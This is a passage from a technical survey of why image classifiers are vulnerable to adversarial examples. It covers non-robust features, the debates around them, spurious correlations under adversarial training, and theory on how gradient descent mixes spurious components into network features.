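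Narang and colleagues vary an exponent q that sets how strongly the learner favours the constant. With n training points, the number of features is nᵖ for a fixed p above 1, and the constant gets a share n^(−q) of the total feature weighting. As n grows, c approaches 1 if q is below 1 and 0 if q is above 1. For a budget of 2/n, which also tends to 0, the attacked error therefore tends to 0 when q < 1 and to 1 when q > 1. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, because the jump appears as n goes to infinity. Standard error tends to 0 for all q below p, so for q between 1 and p the classifier is almost perfectly accurate but vulnerable everywhere.

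Standard accuracy stays high because the spurious part is concentrated near the training points. In earlier models with statistically independent features, the spurious part is equally likely to upset the prediction at any test point, and standard accuracy fails once q exceeds (p + 1)/2. For p = 2, this threshold is 1.5, compared with 2 for sine and cosine features.

Narang and colleagues also tried training points drawn at random instead of evenly spaced. In their plots, the attacked error rose at the same critical weight on the true feature, but more gradually, and it levelled off near 63% rather than 100%. A heuristic calculation explains this ceiling. With a budget of 1/n, about 37% (1/e) of test points have no training point, and therefore no dip, within reach. With evenly spaced points, replacing the sines and cosines with polynomial features gave a similar transition.

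This model lacks several commonly suspected causes of adversarial examples. It has one input dimension, no mislabelled examples and a true function that the learner could represent exactly. Adversarial examples still appear because of which exact fit the learner selects. However, the features are fixed in advance, and the learner only sets their weights. The critical value of one sixth comes from the shape of sums of cosines, and there is no reason to expect the same value in a deep network that learns its features.

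### From one weight vector to a network

For a deep network, the nearest equivalent of the two-direction calculation is local. At a correctly classified input, the margin is the score of the right class minus that of its closest rival. Dividing the margin by the length of the part of its gradient that leaves the true label unchanged estimates the shortest perturbation that changes the network's prediction but not the true label. The gradient differs from input to input, so a network has a distribution of spurious-to-signal ratios. One can measure the margin and the gradient, but cannot divide the gradient cleanly into signal and spurious parts, because the direction u is unknown for real inputs such as photographs.

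Synthetic data avoid the second difficulty, because the signal is known. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) uses such data and measures, for each input, the network's correlation with the true feature and its correlation with the random noise in that input. If a network memorises noise instead of learning the signal, the noise correlation is large on training inputs but very likely close to zero on new ones, whose noise is independent. A ratio computed on training data can therefore differ greatly from one computed on test data. A low noise correlation on a new input does not prove that the input is safe from attack, because an attacker would add the memorised pattern that the input lacks, at least in the linear models.

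The local estimate also assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over a distance of ε. If the gradient turns towards a spurious direction within that distance, the boundary is closer than the estimate suggests, and a network with a flat output around each input can look safe when it isn't. The linear formulas also take θ as given. They give the damage for a particular ratio, but the ratio depends on the data and the training algorithm.

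## Fragile but predictive patterns in the data

A classifier's training data partly determines how much spurious weight it learns. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that ordinary image datasets are full of non-robust features, which are fragile patterns that help predict the label, and that ordinary training gives weight to them as readily as to ears and tails. If so, fixing flaws in networks or training methods will not eliminate adversarial examples, because part of the vulnerability comes from features that work on ordinary images.

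In their formal definitions, Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature f to have mean zero and variance 1 over the data. With labels y = ±1, the feature is ρ-useful if y·f(x) averages at least ρ, and γ-robustly useful if the average is still at least γ under attack. For a non-robust feature, the average is clearly above zero without an attack but negative under attack.

In the simplest training loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, only a feature's usefulness, ρ, matters. Ordinary training therefore treats two features with the same ρ alike, even if one loses its usefulness under attack.

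These definitions depend on the data and the attacker but not on any network, so the claim can be tested. If the data are a cause of adversarial vulnerability, changing only the data should change how robust an ordinarily trained network is.

### Filtering the training images

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used the features learned by a trained network instead. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The network's last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), and its output layer is a linear classifier on those numbers, so the entries of g(x) are the features the network uses.

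For each training image x with label y, they picked another training image at random, whatever its class. They altered this second image over 1,000 gradient steps until its g-values, which are the robust network's features, nearly matched those of x, and labeled the result y. Everything else in the new image comes from the random picture and should not correlate with y, provided that the gradient steps don't change the other features.

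They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure using g from an ordinarily trained network.

| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
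| Ordinary, filtered through robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered through ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the filtered images thus produced a partly robust network. Longer attacks of up to 2,500 steps hardly lowered its accuracy further. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the network that supplied g, so the filtered images do not simply encode the old network's weights.

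The new network is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because filtered images differ from real ones. In a variant that started from random noise instead of other photographs, the new network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 was 62% on filtered test images and 48% on real ones.

### Learning from wrong labels

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features were useful for predicting the labels. They chose a target class t for each training image and perturbed the image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 so that an ordinarily trained network classified it as t. They then changed its label to t. To a person, the images look like normal photographs with wrong labels.

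In the random version of this dataset, t is a random class. In the deterministic version, t is the next class in the list, so every dog gets the label "frog". Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on the relabelled images and tested them on unaltered images with their true labels. They repeated the experiment with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which consists of nine broad animal groups from the large photograph collection ImageNet.

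| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Networks trained on labels that look wrong score far above 10%, the score for guessing, on real CIFAR-10 photographs. In a picture of a dog labelled "frog", the main thing that connects the picture to its label is the perturbation. The high scores therefore imply that the added patterns also occur in real frog photographs, often enough to help identify them. If the perturbation exploited only a quirk of the attacked network, such as a direction to which it gives weight although real frogs and real dogs do not differ along it, a new network could learn that quirk perfectly and still score about 10% on real photographs.

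The random version can still let a network learn from robust features, a possibility Gabriel Goh explored in a comment on the paper in the online journal *Distill*. Consider a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but an attack aimed at "cat" then shifts it upwards and restores a little of that correlation. A new network could learn the real cat feature from this weak correlation. Goh found that such leakage does yield a small amount of test accuracy. Leakage may also explain why test accuracy was still 25.2% when Ilyas and colleagues made the random dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, which should have few non-robust features to exploit.

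The deterministic version closes the loophole. A dog labelled "frog" still has the robust features of a dog, because a small perturbation can't reverse them. A network that relied on those features would learn to call dogs frogs, which counts as an error in the test. The network trained on this dataset gave real test images their true label 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time. When the perturbations were made against an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that the first pair of figures suggests networks can prefer non-robust features even when robust ones also predict the training labels.

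This preference depends on the set-up. In a replication by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy on true labels was 62.0% for the random version and 33.4% for the deterministic one. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used a smaller network and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the new network chose the next class more often (40.4%) than the true one (23.7%). With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it chose the next class less often (27.3%) than the true one (33.2%). The networks learned something from non-robust features in every case, but those features did not always outweigh the visible ones.

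Eric Wallace suggested in another comment that the new network merely copies the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the effect occurs across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could be learning the same features, but that is what they had claimed. If the attacked features were useless on real images, a network that copied them would perform badly on real images.

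If non-robust features are properties of the data, separately trained networks should learn similar ones, and an adversarial example made for one network should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the deterministic dataset, which they made by attacking a ResNet-50. The better an architecture then scored on real test images, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Their account predicts this trend, though five architectures are a small sample.

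### Why low-variance directions get so much weight

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which the non-robust features can be seen in the formulas. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The classifier that fits these data best has weights Σ⁻¹μ. Dividing by the variance gives a large weight to directions along which inputs vary little, even if the class centres are close together there. A short step in ℓ2 distance along such a direction changes the output a lot. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attack adds the least loss when the variance is the same in every direction. The theorem uses a penalty on the size of the perturbation instead of a fixed budget.

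Adversarial training against an ℓ2 attacker leaves the estimated centres unchanged but raises the estimated variances. A true variance of σ² becomes

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where 1/λ grows with the budget. The theorem holds for budgets below some limit, and for a slightly relaxed attacker that becomes equivalent to the ℓ2 attacker as the dimension goes to infinity.

Suppose the class centres are equally far apart along two directions with variances 1 and 0.01. Ordinary training gives the low-variance direction 100 times the weight of the other. Adversarial training with 1/λ = 0.1 raises the estimated variances to about 1.19 and 0.14, so the low-variance direction gets only about 9 times the weight. Both directions carry real information about the class, so adversarial training loses some standard accuracy here, as it does in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues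 note that in other examples a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training does not find it.

### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran showed that attackers can also succeed without using any feature that generalises. He trained eleven networks of the same kind from different random starting points and attacked one of them. An ordinary targeted attack follows the gradient that makes the attacked network favour the target class. Nakkiran added the average gradient that keeps the other ten networks confident in the true class. The resulting perturbation fools the attacked network and leaves the others unaffected.

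He tested these perturbations on newly trained networks that had played no part in making them, then repeated the next-class experiment. These are his results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training on perturbed images: true class | After training on perturbed images: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
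| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His perturbations succeed almost as often as ordinary ones, but a new network trained on them learns nothing from them about real images. It learns to match the visible content with the wrong labels, as a person would. Results were similar for ℓ2 perturbations.

In a second example, Nakkiran used data with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the images have wrong labels. A simple linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the training data.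 Nakkiran's explanation is that the network learns the correct boundary early and becomes vulnerable when it has to change its output steeply to fit the mislabelled images. The spurious component here is memorised noise, and the vulnerability requires both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant only that fixing flaws such as overfitting would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the dataset is the only cause. They thought Nakkiran's results supported their account of transfer, since the perturbations that failed to fool other networks were also useless for training them. When they added his dataset to their plot of learnability against transfer, it fell on the existing trend line.

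This exchange left little disagreement about the experiments. Nakkiran himself concluded that adversarial examples can be of either kind, and that the standard gradient attack tends to find features. How often the attack does so has to be measured.

Nakkiran pointed out that the original experiment also has a security implication. Suppose an attacker perturbs every CIFAR-10 training image imperceptibly towards the next class but leaves the correct labels in place. This is the deterministic dataset with every label moved back by one, so a network trained on it should move its predictions back by one too. From the 43.7% figure, he inferred that the attacker could make the network assign real images to the previous class that often, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

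### What makes a feature non-robust

The definitions attracted objections of their own. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, examined linear features f(x) = a·x/√(aᵀΣa), where Σ is the covariance of the data and the denominator gives f unit variance. Under attack, a feature's average agreement with the label is

E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖*/√(aᵀΣa),

where E[y·f(x)] is the average without an attack and ‖a‖* is the dual norm of the weights. A feature is therefore fragile if its weight vector is long compared with the spread it produces over the data.

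Goh looked for useful but fragile features among the principal directions of CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, but none stood out. Features that captured fine detail were fragile but also less useful. However, he found two ways to construct useful but fragile features.

One way to predict the label is to add up many fragile features, each with the sign that agrees with the label, as Tsipras and colleagues do with their weak coordinates. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

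The other way to get a useful but non-robust feature is to mix a useless feature into a good one. Suppose that inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along a direction u, where the product of position and label averages 0.8, and a standard deviation of only 0.01 along v, where position is unrelated to the label. Alone, u is robust to an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.1, who can lower its usefulness only from 0.8 to 0.7. The mixture u + 10v is almost as useful, at about 0.80, because inputs hardly vary along v. But the same attacker can lower its usefulness by 1.0, to −0.20. The mixture is therefore useful and non-robust, although v contributes nothing to its usefulness. In the two-direction model of the previous section, a classifier with a spurious-to-signal ratio of 10 is such a feature.

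Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definitions allow this but argued that their experiments show it is not the full explanation. If attacked networks relied only on contaminated features, the perturbations in the deterministic dataset would alter v and leave u pointing to the original class. A new network trained on that dataset would learn a useless v and associate u with the wrong label, so it would do worse than chance on real images. Training on Nakkiran's perturbations has that effect, but training on ordinary ones does not. The experiment is therefore a stricter test than the definition and a better guide to what "non-robust feature" should mean.

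Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous. He argued that for any robust feature, one can define another function that has the same value on every real input but changes abruptly close to each one. This function is as useful as the original but not robust, so every dataset contains non-robust features in this sense. The definition needs to limit which functions count, for example to those that a particular kind of network tends to learn. The claim that a dataset contains non-robust features is then no longer about the data alone.

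*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) presents evidence that non-robust features in ordinarily trained networks typically respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can interpret. This suggests that the fragile patterns are not just statistical traces of how the images were collected or processed. For instance, a feature might respond to a fine texture within fur. A perturbation that adds the texture without the fur would look meaningless to a person, even though the network learned the texture from real animals.

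If this is right, robust and ordinary networks rely on overlapping patterns, and attacks on robust networks should also work on ordinary ones. Springer and colleagues tested this and found that adversarial examples generated on robust networks transferred better than those generated on ordinary ones. Entanglement also makes it doubtful that anyone can filter a dataset down to its robust features, because the small patterns come with the large ones.

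### How many attacks use predictive features

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often ordinary attacks use features of the data. They attacked one network and checked the effect on four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. Let p be the average of the four networks' predicted class probabilities for the original image, and p′ the same average for the perturbed one. Their metric is

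(distance between p and p′) / (typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes),

where the distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' output about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would. A value near 0 marks the example as an adversarial bug.

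Two experiments checked the metric. In the first, new networks trained on relabelled datasets built from Nakkiran-style perturbations, which score low on the metric, reached only 11.3% accuracy on real images with the random version of the dataset and 7.8% with the deterministic version. In the second, adversarial examples were put through the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Examples with ordinary perturbations kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Only 3.9% of the Nakkiran-style examples kept theirs, and 85.7% returned to their original class.

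The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value of at least 0.10, for different ℓ∞ budgets. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.7% | 60.4% | 85.5% | 99.8% | – | – |
| SAM | 72.2% | 83.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | – | – |
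| Adversarial | – | – | 57.2% | 63.4% | 75.5% | 96.5% |
| Ordinary, on filtered images | – | 59.7% | 69.1% | 90.4% | – | – |

With a small budget, most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploit bugs. As the budget grows, the gradient attack comes to rely almost entirely on features that the other networks share. Crawford and colleagues describe this as a threshold in the budget, but it is a rise in the share of successful attacks that use predictive features, not in the share of inputs that are vulnerable. For the adversarially trained network, the same rise requires a much larger budget, and far fewer attacks succeed as the budget grows.

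These shares come from a lenient test of the feature account. Even the strictest of the three cut-offs that Crawford and colleagues report, 0.10, only requires the other networks' output to move a tenth of the way from one class to another. The four networks also had the same architecture and training data as the attacked one, so some of what they have in common with it may be a flaw rather than a pattern that predicts labels on new images.

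SAM made bugs rarer at small budgets but left the features as fragile as before, which shows that one weakness can be reduced without the other. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the data features was 0.38 with both ordinary training and SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

Crawford and colleagues also replicated the experiment with images filtered through a robust network. The network trained on filtered images had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, 90.4% of the successful attacks on the filtered-data network met the cut-off for using predictive features. If filtering had removed the non-robust features and only failed to prevent bugs, most of these attacks should have been bugs.

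They then used this network to filter the images a second time. The results resembled the random starting pictures rather than the images whose labels they carried, just as when an ordinary network did the filtering. The network had evidently learned patterns that people can't see. Crawford and colleagues explain this by entanglement, meaning that robust features contain smaller, useful, non-robust ones, which ordinary training on the filtered images can pick up again. The 2019 experiment still shows that changing the data can make ordinary training produce a more robust network at small budgets, but it does not show that the filtered images contained only robust features.

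### Finding the patterns without attacking a network

In all these experiments, a trained network determines which patterns the researchers study. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, asked whether they could use the dataset's statistics alone to find directions that cause a particular error, without optimising an attack on any network. They searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. They then tested the remaining patterns on trained networks.

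The patterns changed the networks' predictions in predictable ways. They were more targeted than generic image corruptions and worked across different architectures. Mandal and colleagues compare them to backdoor triggers, which an attacker plants in training data so that a network will later respond to them, although nobody planted these patterns. They conclude that anyone checking a dataset should treat its misleading patterns as a possible route of attack as well as a source of bias.

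This supports the view that some vulnerability comes from the data, without the worry that the perturbation merely reflects one network's quirks. However, such a pattern is a non-robust feature only if it is faint enough to fit within the perturbation budget.

### Misleading correlations are a different problem

A network that is robust to small perturbations may still rely on misleading correlations. For example, a photograph's background often predicts the object in the foreground but doesn't determine it, so a network that relies on the background may misclassify a camel photographed indoors. In this context, the spurious component is a correlation of this kind, whether or not it is fragile. "Distributional robustness" means maintaining accuracy when the test data differ from the training data, for instance because such a correlation no longer holds.

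Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed that adversarial training can increase reliance on these correlations. They studied linear regression, in which the model predicts a number y by θ·x. The inputs are Gaussian, and y depends only on a set of core features plus noise. Spurious features correlate with the core ones but have no effect of their own on y. An attacker with budget ε can increase the size of any prediction error by ε‖θ‖*, so the adversarial loss is the average of

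(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖*)².

For Gaussian data, they prove that this average equals

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖*)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. Adversarial training therefore balances accuracy, which calls for a small σ, against the dual norm of the weights. The norm term can favour spurious features.

A stripped-down case makes the effect of each norm clear. Suppose that y equals a core feature x₁, and that in the training data a spurious feature x₂ is always k times x₁. The model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, which is exactly right whenever a + kb = 1. Adversarial training then picks the weights with the smallest dual norm:

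- Against an ℓ2 attacker, the norm is √(a² + b²), which is smallest when b = ka. The spurious feature gets weight whatever its scale.
- An ℓ1 attacker has a limit on the sum of the changes to all features. The dual norm is the larger of |a| and |b|, which is smallest when the two weights are equal.
- Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the norm is |a| + |b|. If k is below 1, all the weight goes to the core feature. If k is above 1, it all goes to the spurious one.

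ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers have to split their budget among the features, so a model gains by spreading its weight across them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help. A spurious feature is useful against this attacker only if its values are so large that a change of ε hardly matters.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with two core and three spurious features and imperfect correlations. As the budget grew, ℓ1 and ℓ2 training moved more of the squared weight onto the spurious features. ℓ∞ training did so only after they scaled those features up. When they broke the correlations, models that used all the features degraded more than models restricted to the core ones.

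They also tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two sizes of ResNet, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, and five perturbation budgets for each combination. On a benchmark that adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ImageNet pictures, damaging objects and backgrounds alike, the networks' accuracy stayed roughly proportional to their ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unfamiliar settings, positions and viewpoints, they lost more accuracy than expected from their lower ImageNet scores. Tests on other benchmarks confirmed that these networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, especially after ℓ2 training.

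Correlations that still held at test time improved accuracy under attack, and stronger ones improved it more. This contradicts the simple view that misleading correlations are the root of adversarial vulnerability, though Moayeri and colleagues allow that the correlations that help may differ from the ones others have blamed. A background covers much of the image, and a small perturbation can't easily replace it. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, it can be a robustly useful feature as long as it still predicts the label.

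The trade-off is not universal. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identified conditions in which ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Their core feature always matches the label, while the spurious one matches it with probability ζ in training and half the time in the test. Each feature is Gaussian around a positive or negative mean. Its separability, m₁ for the core feature and m₂ for the spurious one, is the squared distance of that mean from zero, measured relative to the noise. If the classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight τ, its accuracy is

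Φ((m₁ ± τm₂)/√(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

with a plus sign for inputs on which the spurious feature matches the label and a minus sign for the others.

With m₁ = m₂ = 4 and no spurious weight, accuracy is 97.7% on both groups. At τ = 0.3, it is 99.4% where the spurious feature matches and 91.0% where it does not. If 95% of the training inputs match, training accuracy rises to 98.9%, so ordinary training favors using the spurious feature, even though accuracy on the balanced test falls to 95.2%.

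Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change at every step. Wang, Pan and Wang instead trained a classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data once, and trained a second classifier on the result. With moderately biased data, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test over a wide range of separabilities. With highly biased data, they improved accuracy only if the core feature was the easier one to separate.

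A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose both features have means of ±1 and the attacker shifts each by 0.2 against the label. The core feature's average agreement with the label falls from 1 to 0.8, a loss of one fifth. If the spurious feature matches the label 75% of the time, its average agreement falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of two fifths, so the second classifier has less reason to use it. At ζ = 0.95, it falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the two features lose about the same share. If the spurious feature also has means of ±2, its agreement falls only from 1.8 to 1.6, so the attack makes it more useful relative to the core feature. An ℓ2 attacker instead shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, which does the most damage to the feature the classifier relies on most.

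Wang, Pan and Wang found similar behaviour when they perturbed the data at every training step, as real adversarial training does, but they used synthetic Gaussian data and smaller budgets than Moayeri and colleagues. The twenty-model comparison is more direct evidence for networks trained on photographs, and it found that adversarial training increased reliance on backgrounds.

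## How gradient descent mixes spurious components into features

On the data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. On other data such a classifier exists, and the network has enough neurons to represent it, but gradient descent, the standard training method, still produces a fragile one. Both classifiers fit the training examples about equally well, so the data can't fully explain this result. Gradient descent must tend towards the fragile classifier, and researchers call this kind of tendency an algorithm's implicit bias.

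Most theorems on the subject concern two-layer ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron has a weight vector w and a bias b and computes max(0, w·x + b), so it outputs zero unless the input x lies far enough along w. The network adds the outputs of some neurons (plus neurons) and subtracts those of the others (minus neurons). A gradient step on an example x with label y = ±1 adds a small multiple of yx to the weights of every plus neuron that x activates and subtracts it from those of every minus neuron that x activates. The multiple shrinks as the network fits the example better. Unless training also shrinks the weights directly, a trained neuron's weights are therefore its random starting values plus a weighted sum of training inputs, and either part can contain spurious components.

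### Neurons that add up cluster directions

Suppose the inputs form k clusters, each labelled +1 or −1. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ are orthogonal and have length √d, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. A robust network can have one neuron per cluster, with a bias that keeps the neuron's output at zero for all the other clusters. To fool that network, an attacker must move an input a substantial part of the way to another centre, a distance of order √d.

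Gradient descent finds a simpler solution. Every positive example adds a multiple of itself to the plus neurons and the noise averages out, so each plus neuron ends up with roughly the sum of all the positive centres. The minus neurons likewise learn the sum of the negative centres. These sums classify ordinary inputs almost perfectly, so specialising the neurons would reduce the loss very little.

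Suppose half the clusters are positive and the weights of such a network are scaled so that an input from a positive cluster gives the plus neurons a value of about 1 and the minus neurons about 0. The attacker subtracts μⱼ/k for every positive centre and adds μⱼ/k for every negative one. This lowers the first value by ½ and raises the second by ½, which brings the input to the decision boundary. The perturbation consists of k perpendicular pieces, each of length √d/k, so its total length is √(d/k), which is smaller than √d by a factor of √k.

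For an input in a given positive cluster, the signal direction is that cluster's centre, and the other positive centres form the spurious component of the plus neurons. With ten clusters, the spurious-to-signal ratio is 2, and the attacked input lies on the decision boundary even though it keeps 90% of its own centre.

The share of inputs that are vulnerable rises sharply near a threshold in the attacker's budget. For k = 10 clusters in d = 3,072 dimensions, the error of this idealised network climbs from 10% to 90% as the budget grows from about 16 to 19. As d/k tends to infinity, the rise becomes a jump at √(d/k), which makes it a phase transition. In the ten-cluster example, though, the perturbation isn't tiny compared with the length of an input, about 78, or half the distance between two cluster centres, about 39.

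In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei and colleagues proved a result of this kind for nearly orthogonal centres, with cosines of at most order 1/k. If a two-layer ReLU network already classifies its training set correctly and training continues indefinitely, the network approaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin relative to the size of the weights. They showed that every such solution has almost perfect standard accuracy but is vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations of order √(d/k), even though some network is robust to perturbations of order √d.

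Training can approach that limit slowly, with an error that shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore analyses a finite number of steps and proves that the weights come close to the sums of centres described above. This confirmed a conjecture by Min and Vidal in a slightly different setting. The theorem assumes exactly orthogonal centres of equal length, comparable numbers of positive and negative clusters, fixed output weights and very small starting weights. With k clusters, it also requires at least on the order of k⁷ examples and k¹⁰ dimensions. For ten clusters, k¹⁰ is ten billion, but a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions produced the same averaging.

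More detailed labels solve the problem in this model. If each training example is labelled with its cluster, numbered 1 to k, instead of ±1, gradient descent learns one centre per group of neurons. Merging the k outputs into two classes then gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. Li and colleagues show that the detailed labels don't guarantee this robustness by constructing another network that also predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is as fragile as the one trained on two labels. Each of its neurons contains the sum of the centres on its side as well as its own centre. Gradient descent's implicit bias therefore harms robustness when training uses two labels but helps when it uses k.

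Li and colleagues also tested this on images. They retrained the last two layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using either the ten original labels or two labels that each covered five classes. Each neuron's weights correlated about equally with all five classes in its group when trained with two labels, but mainly with one class when trained with ten. ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch were also more robust with ten labels than with two, both on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, where the two labels were odd and even.

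Networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels are still very fragile, so merged classes can explain only part of the vulnerability. Li and colleagues conjecture that a network may also combine many small, meaningful features of one class into a single fragile one. They cite experiments in which labels for object parts made recognition more robust, as one would expect if the conjecture were true.

### One true feature and a dense mixture of the rest

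In feature averaging, the neurons never specialise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied data on which they do specialise and the network is fragile anyway. Each input is a sparse combination of features,

x = Σ zⱼMⱼ + noise,

where M₁, …, M_d are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Only about k of the d coefficients zⱼ are nonzero in any one input, where k now stands for this number and is less than √d. The nonzero coefficients have sizes between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of Σ w*ⱼzⱼ, with every w*ⱼ of order 1, so all features matter about equally. Models of this type, known as sparse coding, are common descriptions of images, text and speech.

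The theorems are about very large d, but round numbers can illustrate the theory. Suppose there are a million features, 400 of them are present in each input with coefficients of ±0.05, and every w*ⱼ is ±1. The signal part of an input then has length 1, and the sum that determines the label is typically about ±1.

A linear classifier that simply computes this sum is very fragile. An attacker who changes each of the million coefficients by 0.000001 shifts the sum by 1, with a perturbation of length 0.001. Random noise of length 1 also changes each coefficient by only about 0.001, but its combined effect on the sum is as large as the sum itself.

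A network can avoid both problems by using its biases to ignore small coefficients. Each feature gets its own pair of neurons, one for each sign, which output zero when the coefficient's magnitude is below 0.025. Small changes then affect the output only through the 400 features that are present, so shifting the sum by 1 takes a perturbation of length about 0.05, fifty times longer than before. In general, this network withstands ℓ2 perturbations much shorter than 1/√k, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that no classifier can do better by more than a constant factor.

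Ordinary training produces nearly this network. By chance, some neurons start with a slightly higher correlation with one feature than with any other. Gradient descent increases the correlation fastest where it is already highest, so the small lead grows until the feature dominates the neuron's weights. If the network has slightly more neurons than features, every feature gets at least one such neuron. The network's accuracy is still around 50% during this stage.

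The trouble comes afterwards, when the loss starts to fall. Each step adds multiples of y·x to a neuron's weights, for the inputs x that activate it. Those inputs contain the neuron's own feature but also others. Their average effect along the direction Σ w*ⱼMⱼ is proportional to the average of y·Σ w*ⱼzⱼ, and this product is never negative, because y is the sign of the sum. So every neuron steadily accumulates a bit of every feature. Apart from scale and constant factors, the weights of a neuron for feature j become

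w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ w*ᵢMᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other features. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term the dense mixture. It is the spurious component in this theory. Gradient descent would add it even if the neurons started as pure features, because each step depends only on whether a direction correlates with the label at that moment, not on whether the direction would make a good classifier.

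The mixture has little effect on an ordinary input. In the example, every other feature has a weight of 0.0004 in the neuron, but an input contains only 400 features, with mixed signs. The mixture therefore contributes about 0.0004 to the neuron's value, compared with 0.05 from the neuron's own feature. Across the 400 active neurons, it adds up to about 0.16, compared with about 1 from the true features, and without noise it has the right sign. Gradient descent doesn't remove the mixture because doing so wouldn't lower the ordinary loss.

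An attacker can change the output much more by perturbing the input along the mixture. The mixture has a length of 0.4, so a perturbation of length τ along it changes each neuron's value by 0.4τ. The 400 active neurons all change in the same direction, so the output moves by 160τ. A perturbation of length about 0.006 is enough to cancel an output of 1, about an eighth of the length the pure network would require.

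The spurious-to-signal ratio is 0.4 in a single neuron but 8 in the gradient of the whole network. The 400 spurious components point the same way, so they add up to a length of 400 × 0.4 = 160. The 400 true features are at right angles to one another and add up to a length of only √400 = 20.

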